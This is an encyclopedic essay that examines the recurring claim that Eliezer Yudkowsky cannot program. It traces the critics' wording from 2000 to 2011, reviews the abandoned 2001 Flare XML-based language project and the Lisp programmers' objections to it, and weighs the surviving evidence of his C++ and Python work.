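# The claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky cannot program

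## The claim and where it appeared

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence, and one of the first people to argue at length that a machine much smarter than humans could destroy humanity. He is self-taught and did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he became the researcher at a new non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a web forum about rationality that hosted much of the early argument over AI risk. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a New York Times bestseller. For much of this time, critics have said that he cannot program or has never written any code.

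It was reasonable to ask what programs Yudkowsky had written because, unlike most people who warn about a technology, he proposed to build it. The Singularity Institute planned to create a "seed AI", his term for an AI that understands and rewrites its own source code to improve itself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), his outline of a route to smarter-than-human minds, he wrote of the future it described, "I intend to spend my life making it real." The goal soon became a "Friendly AI", one designed so that its goals benefit people, and the institute still meant to write it. In July 2001 a mailing-list member who went by Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers develop software together. Yudkowsky (2001), in a reply headed *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, answered that some tools might suit that approach, but that the AI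 itself would probably need "a very tightly knit team" and might take a great deal of coding before it could do anything impressive.

### Three claims under one line

People who say that Yudkowsky can't program may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

- The literal claim is that he has never written a computer program. One program refutes it, however short or clumsy, provided that he wrote it.
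- The ability claim is that he cannot program at the level of a competent professional. A small script leaves this open. A body of his code that working programmers judge sound would refute it, and so would a good score in a timed programming contest. Testimony from colleagues who had built software with him would count too, though for less.
- The track-record claim is that he has released no substantial software and built no notable AI system. A single counterexample would refute this as well, but it would have to be a large one. Released software is public, so a long absence of it counts for a good deal here, even if people can argue over "substantial" and "notable".

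If the literal claim were true, the other two would almost certainly be true as well, but they could be true without it. Many competent programmers have released nothing under their own names, because an employer owns their work or because they moved on to something else, so an empty public record is only weak evidence about skill. Critics and defenders can easily substitute one claim for another, probably without noticing. A critic can start from the empty record, which anyone can observe, and restate it as the literal claim, which sounds worse. A defender can produce one script and act as though it settled the question of skill.

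### A friend's complaint in 2000

The earliest dated instance found so far is from 14 March 2000, four months before the Singularity Institute existed. It appeared on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life and intelligence. Robert Bradbury had remarked in passing that the hard part was whether good AI would take five years or twenty, and that this depended on Yudkowsky and a few others. Damien Broderick (2000), an Australian science-fiction writer, objected in *AI done here cheap*, which he signed "the worst programmer in the known universe". He said that he loved Yudkowsky "like a son" and admired his intelligence, but that up to then "all he's done is talk a good game". Broderick would have liked "to see some code that does something in the world", or commercial success, before the list took one of its members for "the new Knuth"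 (Donald Knuth wrote the standard multi-volume work on algorithms).

This is only the track-record claim. Broderick said that nobody had seen any code by Yudkowsky that mattered, not that Yudkowsky couldn't write code.

Yudkowsky (2000) replied the same evening, conceding the fact but disputing its importance. He wrote that he had never claimed to have done more than talk, and that his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, "isn't working code, no". He argued that an AI program that failed to advance the state of the art would be "just an ego trip", and that one that did advance it would take full-time work that nobody was paying him to do. He compared himself with Eric Drexler, the early theorist of nanotechnology, who took twelve years to get from his first paper to the technical book *Nanosystems* and had still produced no hardware. Yudkowsky added that even if he wrote an AI that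 proved the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, "someone would still say I was a poseur". He admitted to being annoyed. The argument continued for at least another week. On 22 March, Aaron Davidson (2000), who had been reading without posting, joined in from a computer-science address at the University of Alberta.

By Yudkowsky's own account, the track-record claim was true in March 2000. He defended himself partly by saying that he lacked funding and was spending most of his time setting up an organisation to support the work. That organisation opened in July, so anyone who repeated Broderick's complaint a few years later had a better case than Broderick did.

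An older example may well exist. Likely places to find one are the Extropians archive, which is large, and SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started for discussing the far future of technology. By about 2008 the demand was familiar enough to joke about. A commenter called Ben_Jones wrote "show us the code" under one of Yudkowsky's blog posts and added that he was kidding.

### The anonymous expert of 2010

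The literal claim appeared secondhand on LessWrong in August 2010. XiXiDu, a pseudonymous user who gave money to the Singularity Institute, had published a long post asking whether the institute's claims had any support beyond their own internal consistency. He also asked why people such as the writer Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did not seem alarmed. In the discussion, he said he might write to some experts and ask them. He then posted the first reply he received, without the sender's name.

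The sender dismissed the "haphazard musings of a high school dropout" who had "never written a single computer program" yet claimed expertise in AI. Most of the message made other points. The sender wrote that few AI researchers, cognitive scientists or philosophers took Friendly AI seriously, and that the institute's reasoning ignored the uncertainty at every step. The sender compared this reasoning to filling in every unknown in the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of alien civilisations, and then founding a church on the result. That objection does not depend on whether Yudkowsky can program.

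XiXiDu later added a note to his comment acknowledging that his correspondent might have been dishonest or ill-informed, after someone told him that the person was "stating full ad hominem falsehoods". He did not want to keep spreading what might be personal attacks, but he left the quotation up.

The remark is almost no evidence about whether Yudkowsky can program, because the sender gave no grounds for it and can't now be asked for them. The sender was also slightly wrong to call him a high school dropout, since he left school in the eighth grade and never reached high school. The sender recommended the book *Moral Machines* as the state of the art in building ethical machines, and another user pointed out that the book discusses Yudkowsky. XiXiDu's note is little evidence against the remark, because whoever called the sender's statements false is also anonymous, and XiXiDu did not record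 which statements they meant.

The remark is better evidence of opinion about Yudkowsky than of his programming ability, and XiXiDu used it that way. He set it beside a line in which Yudkowsky told readers that their smart friends were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong", to show what outsiders thought in return. It shows that by 2010 someone XiXiDu counted as an expert held this view of Yudkowsky, or was at least willing to put it in a private message.

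The replies shifted between different versions of the claim. One user doubted that the sender meant the words literally, since even "Hello World", the beginner's exercise that prints a greeting, is a program. This user said the sender would lose credibility if Yudkowsky had written "major applications", which replaced the literal claim with the track-record claim without saying so. Another user cited html2html, a small Python script that Yudkowsky had credited to himself on his website. A third answered that one possibly trivial script set only a very loose lower bound on his ability. Hardly anyone has real programming ability, this user wrote, "so I assume he can't". The user would change their mind if Yudkowsky had a large published software project or a published score from TopCoder, a site for timed programming contests.

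This third user had by then moved to the ability claim and openly disowned the original wording as hyperbole. The user is explicit about where the burden of proof lies, but starts from a guess about any person picked at random. By 2010 Yudkowsky had spent ten years at an institute founded to build an AI, which should shift that guess at least a little, although it is no substitute for seeing code. Of the two proposed tests, a contest score would address the ability claim but leave his track record empty, while a large project of his own would address both.

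### The "Eliza bot" of 2011

A year later the line appeared in *Discussion: Yudkowsky's actual accomplishments besides divulgation* (Raw_Power, 2011), where "divulgation" means popular writing. Raw_Power asked other LessWrong users how to answer the charge that Yudkowsky pretends to be an AI researcher but "probably hasn't written so much as an Eliza bot". Raw_Power admired Yudkowsky's work on rationality and was frustrated at having no reply. Raw_Power did not say who had made the charge.

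ELIZA was a chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them by fixed patterns, swapped the pronouns, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back a question about how long they had been unhappy. If no keyword matched, the program used an all-purpose phrase like "please go on". It had no understanding of anything, and a student today can write a passable imitation in an afternoon. The comparison is insulting because it suggests that a man who planned to build a superhuman mind has not managed even one of the simplest programs that still pass for AI.

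Taken strictly, the sentence is not the literal claim at all. Someone could have written a great deal of software and never a chatbot. It is also a guess, as "probably" concedes. Raw_Power's own question then moved the subject again, to what Yudkowsky had actually accomplished in his field. Most of the answers fitted that broader question:

- he had identified the problem of Friendly AI and its difficult parts;
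- he had devised timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice meant to work for agents that can copy or modify themselves;
- he had run the "AI-box" experiments, role-playing games in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it;
- he had created a working organisation, which one user thought almost certainly mattered more than any code he could have written alone.

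None of these is a program, but two replies in the same discussion were about software. One user answered only "Flare", the name of a programming language that the Singularity Institute had proposed in 2001. Another was 90% confident that Yudkowsky had written an Eliza bot at least once, but gave no source.

One participant thought the premise was out of date, arguing that Yudkowsky had been closer to a researcher in machine ethics since about 2001 to 2003 and, to the user's knowledge, was not claiming to be programming a general AI at the time of the discussion. If that is right, the question mattered less than it had when the institute was explaining why its AI could not be open source, though it still mattered. Another user answered that Yudkowsky was a figurehead on AI risk, and that people weighing his claims and the institute's needed to know what he was good at.

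| Date | Speaker and setting | Words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Broderick, Extropians list | "all he's done is talk a good game" | Track record |
| About 2008 | Ben_Jones, blog comment | "show us the code" (as a joke) | Track record |
| August 2010 | Unnamed expert, quoted by XiXiDu on LessWrong | "never written a single computer program" | Literal |
| 2010 | LessWrong user, in reply | "so I assume he can't" | Ability |
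| 2011 | Unnamed critic, quoted by Raw_Power on LessWrong | "probably hasn't written so much as an Eliza bot" | Track record, worded almost like the literal claim |

### What named critics say instead

Broderick is the only person in the table who made the complaint seriously and under his full name. Other critics who sign their work have tended to criticize something else.

The nearest case is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky found the institute's argument "wrong and poorly argued" and saw no specific evidence that its people were "well-suited to the tasks it has set for itself". The second criticism is about qualifications, but it covers the whole organisation, and programming would be only one of the qualifications in question.

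Five years later Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, described a machine-learning researcher with a very low opinion of Yudkowsky. The researcher pointed to "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", an old page about the people the project needed, and said it was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman admitted that he had at first taken the page for a parody. The harsh judgement again comes second-hand from an unnamed person, and it concerns how the page reads rather than any code.

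*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay against giving his views special weight, uses the phrase "track record" to refer to his past judgements about technology and its dangers. More recent critics challenge his argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), from the AI company Mechanize, call Yudkowsky the central figure of the AI safety community and argue that nothing could count against his story. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, accuses him of "sloppy thinking or hyperbole" and says that he never explains how anyone would succeed in building a superintelligent machine. These four critics are about as well placed as anyone to call Yudkowsky a non-programmer, but they focus on his argument instead.

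No known statement by a named critic from 2023 to 2026 explicitly makes any of the three claims. A named critic has quite possibly made one on a podcast or on social media, where old remarks are hard to find. The two best-known versions, from 2010 and 2011, are hearsay passed on by LessWrong users who did not say where the words came from. Neither version includes a reason to believe it.

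## The Flare programming language project of 2001

By about 1999, Yudkowsky had begun planning Flare, the language that one LessWrong user named in reply to Raw_Power. Flare never became a finished language with users, which would have been strong evidence against the track-record claim. People who want to judge Yudkowsky as a software designer can still read the plans and the arguments he had about them.

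### From "adaptive code" to the launch

In June 1999, mailing-list member Emlyn O'Regan asked whether Yudkowsky had started building the AI he described in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky answered that the hardware and the programmers had to come first. He wanted ordinary software, even word processors and accounting programs, to become "scalable", meaning that a more powerful computer would make it qualitatively better as well as faster. People would then keep buying faster chips, which would give his AI the hardware it needed. He was therefore designing a language for writing such software, and thought it might eventually mature enough for writing the AI itself. He called the new style "adaptive code" and expected it to succeed object-oriented programming, in which programs are built from objects that bundle data with the procedures acting on it.

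He did not use the name Flare in that message. By January 2000 he had made Flare one of the two component technologies in *The Plan to Singularity*, alongside an AI architecture called Aicore. The contents list in his announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, shows Flare Zero, Flare One and Flare Two as separate stages, interleaved with versions of Aicore.

More than a year later there was still no specification to read. Adrian Tymes complained that Flare was supposed to solve problems under the plan, but nobody could see how it would. In April 2001 another list member, Matthew Gingell, doubted that Yudkowsky appreciated how much work even specifying a serious language would take. Yudkowsky replied that he had searched other languages for features to borrow and had found basic design patterns that no existing language supported. He wrote that Flare "simply hasn't made it to the top of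 my to-do list yet", partly because people like Gingell kept asking him for documents. Gingell told him to "accomplish something that can speak for itself", which was roughly what Broderick had wanted the year before.

*PROJ: Flare* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted on 16 July 2001, linked to three informal documents for programmers. Yudkowsky had no funding for Flare, but a programmer in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived, was interested in leading it as an open-source project, part-time and unpaid. Yudkowsky hoped to hand Flare off, and others could still apply to be "the Larry Wall of Flare" (Wall created the language Perl). He warned that the project had not started and might not for some time.

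The project started eight days later. In *Fwd: flare announcement*, Yudkowsky (2001) reported that the institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. The news site KurzweilAI covered the launch the same day in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001).

The Flare project's website listed five people. Myshkin was project manager, Yudkowsky was listed under "Specifications, Architecture", Mike Li was senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker were software engineers. Myshkin answered only to the board, according to the Singularity Institute (2001), so Yudkowsky had no personal authority over him. Yudkowsky's job was to describe the language, and the others seem to have done most of the work of building it. He probably wrote most of the early design documents. He had told the mailing list that people were waiting for him "to start writing things up",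 and one of the three documents is marked "Not written by Dmitriy Myshkin".

### How Flare was meant to work

XML is a text format that stores data as a tree of named elements, each of which can contain others. Programmers mostly use it to pass data between programs. Flare's designers wanted to use it for a program's data, its code, and ideally its state as it runs, such as the current values of its variables.

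In its overview of the language, the Singularity Institute (2001) took as its example an object of type "human" that represents a man called Bob. With a note of his social status attached, Bob would look roughly like this:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
  <hands>2</hands>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

A module called "people" defines what a human is. The interpreter, the program that runs Flare code, uses that definition to read the 2 in `hands` as a number rather than text. Later, the programmer of a different module, "society", records Bob's status by writing `person%.status = 19`, where `person` is a variable that refers to Bob. The interpreter puts the status inside a separate element, `p-society`, which belongs to the "society" module. When code in another module reads Bob's ordinary properties, it gets his hands and legs but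 not his status, so it can't treat the status as part of what "people" defined. That code can still read the status with `person%society.status`.

The institute called this "annotative" programming. The programmer who wrote "people" did not have to foresee that anyone would care about status. Programmers could also annotate a single property, a line of the program, or another annotation in the same way. Python already lets programmers attach a new property to many objects by writing something like `foo.annotation = 5`. But the 5 cannot itself be annotated, and two modules that both use the name "annotation" will overwrite each other's data.

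Few people would want to type XML by hand, so programmers were to write in FlareSpeak, a surface syntax resembling Python. An editor would translate their text into the underlying XML, called FlareCode, and save only the XML. When somebody reopened the program, the editor would generate the FlareSpeak again. The Flare project's *Idioms of Flare* suggested that one editor might show the keywords in French and another might let programmers record comments as speech.

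Lisp, a family of languages dating from the 1950s and long popular in AI research, already stored both programs and data as nested lists. In the Lisp expression `(plus 2 2)`, the first item names the operation and the rest are the things to add, so an item's meaning depends on its position. If someone puts a new item at the front, Lisp treats that item as the operation. The Singularity Institute's unsigned *Goals of Flare* (2001) argued that a Flare element would get its role from its name, so a programmer could add another element without changing what the existing ones meant. An AI studying its own source code could then attach notes to the code as it learned what each part did.

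This is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't depend on XML. Bob's hands and legs are safe because of a rule that modules ignore elements they don't recognise, and Lisp programmers could adopt a similar rule for lists of named items. The institute partly conceded this in the overview, where it called the existence of a standard text format for such trees "pure gravy".

### The argument with Lisp programmers

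On 11 June, in *Flare vs LISP*, Yudkowsky (2001) had to defend Flare against Lisp and admitted that the real answer was that Flare "hasn't been written up yet". He then gave two examples. In the first, "sentence" could have one kind of metadata inside a "prison" object and another inside a "speech" object. He said that Lisp could not easily manage this because it lacked the namespacing features of C++ and Java, which keep identical names in different parts of a program apart. That was wrong for Common Lisp, the main standardised dialect, which has "packages" that separate names in this way and an object system that lets two classes define a property of the same name differently. In the second example, which was better, one module adds data to another module's object and the language itself prevents confusion. Lisp programmers could have built such a scheme, but they would have had to agree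 on it among themselves.

After the July notice, Samantha Atkins, another list member, objected to basing a language for advanced AI on XML, a format for moving data around. She said she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to do it. Yudkowsky replied that for Flare's purposes XML was a tree whose nodes carried metadata, and that the angle brackets mattered only for saving a program to disk or showing its internals to a human.

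Atkins answered with more specific complaints. She said that a tree is a poor fit for many relationships, since real data often forms a network. She added that Lisp programmers can build a language to suit each problem by writing macros, which are code that generates other code. She also said that translating between FlareSpeak and XML would waste computing time, and asked what structure the interpreter would use internally to hold program state and functions it had already read.

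Yudkowsky replied within two hours. He said Flare would have references from one object to another, so it could represent networks and loops. The interpreter would execute the tree directly, which he said he knew was practical because he had written small interpreters when he was younger. FlareSpeak would exist only while a human was looking at the code, so translation would not slow the running program. These are adequate answers to the complaints about hierarchy and wasted time. On macros, he asked why anything possible with lists should be impossible with XML. That is a fair question, but Lisp already had working macros and Flare had none. He also said he had never before heard the claim that Lisp would be superior to Flare, although he had posted *Flare vs LISP* five weeks earlier.

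In the same message, Yudkowsky challenged anyone to add an element to `(plus 2 2)` without breaking it. Gingell posted a few lines of Lisp that added the word `whatever` to the front, and the original expression still came to 4 because the command he used builds a new, longer list and leaves the old one alone. The new list, `(whatever plus 2 2)`, would not have run as an addition, so Gingell had not really met the challenge, but he had also reasonably asked what Yudkowsky meant by "break".

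Some people on the list were hostile, but Reason, who also asked about SourceForge that month, thought XML was the best choice for the institute's aims. He argued largely that it would help the institute recruit the volunteers it needed, because XML was "hot" and many programmers were already building tools for it.

In August the argument reached comp.lang.lisp, an internet discussion group for Lisp programmers, who were unlikely to be neutral. Levi Conley (2001), in *Representing code as XML*, described himself as a Lisp newbie and asked whether Flare might make AI work easier. Wade Humeniuk replied that it would make it much harder. A user called glauber disliked Flare's dependence on a special editor and thought "annotative" was a meaningless invented word. Erik Naggum advised Conley to learn Common Lisp first and look at Flare in a few years, if it matured. Several of those who replied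 suspected that Flare's designers did not know Lisp well, and *Goals of Flare* had admitted that its author had no experience with the language.

Kaz Kylheku made the most substantial criticism, which concerned programs that edit other programs. In Lisp, the text a programmer reads corresponds almost item for item to the tree that represents the program in memory. Lisp can print that tree in the usual notation after any edit, even one that produces nonsense, so a person can look for the mistake. FlareSpeak would have had its own grammar, and an edited tree might not fit it.

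Kylheku illustrated this with C, where programmers write a loop as `for (X; Y; Z) S;`. X sets up the loop, Y is the test for continuing, Z runs after each pass, and S is the work to repeat. Suppose a program handled this loop as the tree `(for (X Y Z) S)` and added a fourth part to make `(for (X Y Z W) S)`. The result is still a valid tree, but C has no four-part loop. Converting it back to C might produce `for (X; Y; Z; W) S;`, which is not legal, or `for (X; Y; Z, W) S;`, which is legal but relies on a guess that W should run alongside Z. It might also just produce an error.

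This was a serious problem for Flare in particular, because the institute wanted a language in which an AI could rewrite its own code, and Flare's main attraction was the freedom to add new elements anywhere. Kylheku, who said he had looked only superficially, was wrong to think that FlareSpeak was a one-way notation that would be lost once the machine had read it. The designers meant to regenerate it from the XML every time. They also required every editor to be able to display any valid FlareCode program. Under that rule, an editor could reject the four-part loop as invalid. But the designers would still have had to decide what counted as valid while letting every module invent new elements, and a programmer looking for the bug that produced an invalid tree might have had only raw XML to read. Yudkowsky did not post in the thread, and no reply by him to this argument is known.

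### What the project produced

When the institute published the overview, it wrote that "no implementation of Flare exists" and that it used the present tense only for convenience. The design was still changing. In the overview, a module writes to its own annotations with `person%.status`, while *Idioms of Flare* puts the percent sign after the dot, as in `bob.%status`. The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August 2001.

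It is unclear whether anyone wrote that line. SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001) has a registration date of 20 July 2001 and a short description of the language, but no user reviews or released files. No working interpreter has turned up elsewhere. Volunteers may have written part of one without releasing it. If a log of their changes survives, it would show who wrote what.

The institute did not expect to have Flare in time for its own AI. The project's home page said the institute would probably have to write "pseudo-Flare programs in Python" for the prototype and switch to Flare later. Flare still remained part of the plan for the AI. *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message about the institute's AI design, describes a young AI that starts out running small pieces of Flare code, gradually replaces many of them with its own thoughts, and eventually rewrites itself in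 machine code.

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Flare's official cancellation under 2003. Neither the institute nor Myshkin is known to have explained it. A lack of money and volunteers' time would be a common reason, but that is a guess.

### Later judgements

The 2011 *Discussion* contains three assessments by people who had looked at the Flare documents. The user jimrandomh said that the documents had lowered his estimate of Yudkowsky's technical skill, though he assumed that Yudkowsky had improved a good deal since. He called the XML basis "a bad technical decision made due to a fad" and added that the project never went anywhere. The remark about fashion has some basis, since the institute wrote in the overview that programming's move towards XML created "an enormous niche ready-made for Flare". Fashion doesn't explain the annotated tree underneath, which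 Yudkowsky defended on technical grounds.

A second user thought jimrandomh slightly too harsh and found the core idea interesting, which was, as the user understood it, a language built on a searchable database of objects. But the user objected to everything around that idea, saying that Yudkowsky had focused on "bizarre details" such as HTML in comments and had made plans that a small team could not carry out "in anything less than a few lifetimes". The user also thought that Flare's supposedly new way of clearing unused objects from memory was decades-old reference counting, in which the computer tracks how many references point to each object. This criticism was a little unfair, because Flare's interpreter was to keep a list of the references themselves. A programmer could learn more from such a list than from a count, but the list would take more work to maintain.

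The project's documents readily support the charge of overreach. *Goals of Flare* opens with a foreword called "Earth needs Flare". It calls for programs that run in parallel by default and can inspect almost everything about themselves, and it promises concepts "that have never been seen before". *Idioms of Flare* proposes that the interpreter introduce random errors during testing, so that programmers would learn to write code that survives them. Five people, probably led by a part-time volunteer, were supposed to build all this.

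The third user had shipped a compiler in a commercial product and was the only one of the three to give any qualifications. This user called Flare "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered, and admitted that most of this poor opinion was hindsight. The user found some of the proposed features attractive and said that JavaScript had a similar form of inheritance. But the user also said that the documents listed features without explaining how they fitted together, and had too few sample programs to show a working programmer why Flare would be worth using.

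Any reader could have made that last criticism in July 2001, and it agrees with what the Lisp programmers said then. Flare is therefore fair evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement as a designer at 21. He had noticed a real inconvenience in existing languages, but he proposed far more than his colleagues could build and dismissed Lisp without knowing it well. Flare is also evidence about whether he finishes projects, although Myshkin and the institute failed to finish it too, and he had wanted to hand the work over from the start.

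Flare is much weaker evidence about whether he could write code. Designing a language is a specialised skill, and many competent programmers would do it badly. The Flare documents complain about Python's missing header files and C++'s dangling pointers, and someone who had never programmed would have had trouble writing them, but writing a knowledgeable document is not the same as writing a program. Flare therefore does little to strengthen or weaken either the ability claim or the literal claim.

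## Other evidence that he has written code

*The Plan to Singularity* states near the top that it "was created by html2html, a Python script written by Eliezer S. Yudkowsky". The copy with this line dates from 25 April 2001. Yudkowsky didn't explain there what the script did. He offered the plan in two versions, one for reading straight through and one for browsing, and html2html may have produced both from a single source text. The script's code seems to be lost. The LessWrong user who assumed in 2010 that Yudkowsky couldn't program had looked for it and found nothing.

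Two days before that date, while arguing with Matthew Gingell about Flare, Yudkowsky described the program he used to maintain his web pages. It read fragments of Python code from an XML file and organised them by their attributes, roughly imitating what Flare was meant to do. He said that he could not use a debugger on the fragments but still worked faster because the design was more modular. When Gingell brought up the effects of long exposure to C++, Yudkowsky answered, "I program Python lately." This program may have been html2html, which he was using on the same website that week, so it is safer to count them as one lost program.

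The only evidence for either program is Yudkowsky's word, but he had little reason to lie. He mentioned one in a credit line and the other as an example in an argument about language design. Broderick had asked to see code a year earlier, which gave Yudkowsky some motive, but if he were inventing a programming record, he would probably have claimed something more impressive than a script for web pages.

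### His own account of his skill

Yudkowsky gave his fullest known description of his programming in May 1999, when he was 19. In a mailing-list discussion of what a 13-year-old should learn, he recommended starting with Java, then posted a follow-up to separate what he knew from what he merely believed.

He had typed in very simple programs in Basic and Logo as a small child, and at about nine had written a few in Hypertalk, a beginner's language for the Macintosh. He did not count this as learning to program. He learned in a MOO, a text-based virtual world that its users can program from the inside, and had about a year's experience there. He then wrote his first program with a graphical interface, using C because it had to run in 32 kilobytes of memory, and advised others against doing the same. He then used Java for six months, followed by "a few years worth" of C++, his strongest language.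 He knew a little JavaScript, could read Perl and Common Lisp, and had only theoretical knowledge of Haskell, Scheme and three other languages.

Most of this is specific and fairly modest, and nobody had challenged him to prove anything. He was less modest about his C++, writing, "I can do the possible elegantly and the impossible via black magic." In the same message he called BeOS, an operating system he had never used, "infinitely superior". His account of what he had done is probably more reliable than his opinion of how well he had done it.

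In the April 2001 message, Yudkowsky told Gingell that he had already been familiar with C++, Python, Perl, Java, Forth, Pascal, Prolog and several others when he wrote his notes on Flare. Two years before, he could read Perl but did not say he could write it, so "familiar" may include languages in which he had written little or nothing.

He did not describe any of this work as paid. No evidence has turned up that he ever had a programming job, though his early autobiography would be a natural place to mention one. There is also no known testimony from anyone who built software with him. Dmitriy Myshkin and the three engineers on the Flare team would be the obvious people to ask.

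### Code that survives

The Flare project's website has an undated, unsigned article that includes some C++. It describes a way to keep different parts of a program up to date with one another, which the author calls the "Causality" pattern. The author wrote the article for a programming journal but never submitted it.

In the article's example, a window shows an object's value in its caption, and the user can change the value by dragging a slider. The caption then has to change too. Programmers often handle this by having the caption sign up with that particular object for news of changes, but then whoever writes the caption has to know which object to sign up with. The article's code avoids this as follows:

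1. Before working out its text, the caption puts itself at the top of a global stack of things that are currently computing.
2. It asks the object for a title. The object reads its value and tells the system that somebody has relied on the piece of memory where the value is stored.
3. The system finds the caption at the top of the stack and records that it depends on that piece of memory.
4. When the user drags the slider, the slider's code changes the value and reports that piece of memory as altered. The system looks up what depends on it, marks the caption as out of date, and recomputes it.

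Three programmers could write the caption, the object and the slider without knowing about each other's work. This is a good design, and Vue, a popular framework for building web pages, now tracks dependencies in much the same way.

The published code is three short functions that rely on classes the article does not print, so nobody could run them as they stand. The author points out a flaw in them: if an error interrupts the caption while it is computing, the caption never comes off the stack. He gives the standard C++ remedy, an object that removes the caption automatically when the function ends, however it ends. According to the article, a fuller sample package for the Macintosh handled such errors, supported several threads running at once, and caught infinite recursion. A working programmer could judge the author's skill much better from that package than from the excerpt.

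Even so, it would be hard to write this article without having built something like the system it describes. The author says that forgetting to mark the caption as up to date was "a frequent headache from my early days". He also warns against extending one version of the technique to anything more complicated than lists, which he did once, in "the most intricate bloody piece of code I have ever written", and would not do again.

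### Who wrote the unsigned pages

The article is evidence about Yudkowsky only if he wrote it. The best way to check is to compare it with the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare*, which is also unsigned, and then compare both with the message he signed in 1999.

*Goals of Flare* claims "substantial experience in C++ but none whatsoever in LISP". It describes writing Hypertalk on the family's Mac Plus, then code for overcrowded MOOs, and later C++. In 1999, Yudkowsky listed the same three in the same order, with C and Java in between. He also said then that he could read Common Lisp, which is compatible with never having written any. *Goals of Flare* also mentions using the Causality pattern in the most complex program the writer had ever written, which ties that page to the article.

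Another page on the Flare project's website, which lists the language's features, also has the note that Myshkin didn't write it. Its author calls the list's numbered levels "a notion I had" and distinguishes them from the old Flare milestones of 1999. Those milestones come from Yudkowsky's own plan, and nobody else on the team is known to have worked on Flare that early.

Yudkowsky very probably wrote all three pages. The foreword to *Goals of Flare* is some evidence against this, because it calls the Singularity Institute "they", as if the writer were an outsider, and Yudkowsky was its researcher. But he may have been writing on behalf of a project that he meant to hand over.

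If so, *Goals of Flare* reports that he had written a C++ system for saving a program's objects to disk, and that he thought XML would have cut the development time by two thirds had he known about it. He had to unlearn the habit of writing his own versions of standard data structures. He also thought he could have saved "a couple of months" on his most complex program by worrying less about speed. These mistakes are common among bright programmers who work alone, with nobody to review their code, and they indicate that he had spent many months programming.

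### After 2001

There is little evidence after that. In 2003 Yudkowsky published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, a tutorial on how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. It had interactive graphs, but the credits list Christian Rovner as the author of the "BayesApplet". It also had small calculators for checking sums, which would have needed only a little JavaScript, and the credits don't separately identify who made them. The tutorial is therefore no evidence that he was still programming, and hardly any evidence that he couldn't, since writers often get help with such things.

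Yudkowsky says on his home page that he works on AI that could rewrite itself, but the works he features there are all essays. No public repository of substantial code by him has turned up, nor has any later statement, up to 2026, about how well he programs. He also tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who shares his name, and says that he does not share that person's opinions. That disclaimer may cover his boast about C++, but he still wrote the programs. This evidence is old, though, and someone who programmed well in 2001 and then stopped would be badly out of practice by now.

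### The test he was offered, and the career he didn't choose

The 2010 commenter had offered to change their mind if shown a large published project or a TopCoder contest score. Another user replied that Yudkowsky had already answered this criticism "somewhere" and pointed to Flare. The user expected Yudkowsky to "figure out coding", a weak defence because it implies that he hadn't yet.

Yudkowsky has no known TopCoder score. The contests reward solving short algorithmic puzzles quickly, and many professional programmers who build reliable software would do poorly, so a bad score would have been much weaker evidence about his ability than a good one. Because competing could have embarrassed him publicly without settling much, the lack of a score is very little evidence that he would have done badly.

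In 2012 another critic on LessWrong wrote that someone can make a lot of money in programming in a couple of years, gain experience, and earn much better credentials than a childhood SAT score. (The SAT is an American college admission test, and Yudkowsky's early score had come up as a sign of his talent.) The critic implied that if Yudkowsky was gifted and could program, it was odd that he had not done this.

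The user who replied agreed that a childhood score says little about real-world effectiveness, and that Yudkowsky's lack of deep mathematical knowledge was a reason to doubt that he would make unusual progress in AI. But the user pointed out that his verbal scores had been even higher than his mathematical ones, and that people with that profile often become writers. He already had a large audience and valued his influence on it. He had no obvious reason to give that up for an engineer's salary at Google, or for a software start-up, which would probably fail even with investors.

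This answers the question about money well. By 2012 Yudkowsky was doing well as a writer, and successful writers rarely change careers to prove that they could have done something else. It is a weaker answer for 2000 to 2003, when his institute planned to write an AI and was developing a programming language. A programmer would then have had good reason to produce code that others could see.

### How much the missing software proves

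An example with invented numbers shows how much the lack of released software should change an open-minded reader's estimate of the chance that Yudkowsky is a competent programmer. If 100 of 200 people with otherwise similar public records are competent programmers, the reader starts at 50%. If 70 of those 100 release nothing large because they work as writers, and 98 of the 100 incompetent people release nothing large either, then 70 of the 168 people with no large release are competent, or about 42%. In this example, the missing software lowers the estimate by only about eight percentage points.

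If the competent people are instead career developers, and only 30 of them release nothing large, the group without a large release shrinks to 128, of whom 30, or about 23%, are competent. Having no large release is then much stronger evidence against competence, because a competent developer is less likely to be in that group.

Yudkowsky falls between the two cases, since he began his career at an institute that planned to build software but has spent most of it writing. If 50 of the 100 competent people released nothing large, the estimate would be about 34%.

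The starting probability that he can program affects the result more than any of this. A reader as sceptical as the 2010 commenter might start at 5% and, using the writers' figures, end at a little under 4%. Almost all of that reader's doubt therefore comes from the starting figure rather than the missing software. But 5% is too low for someone who had described years of C++ programming in detail.

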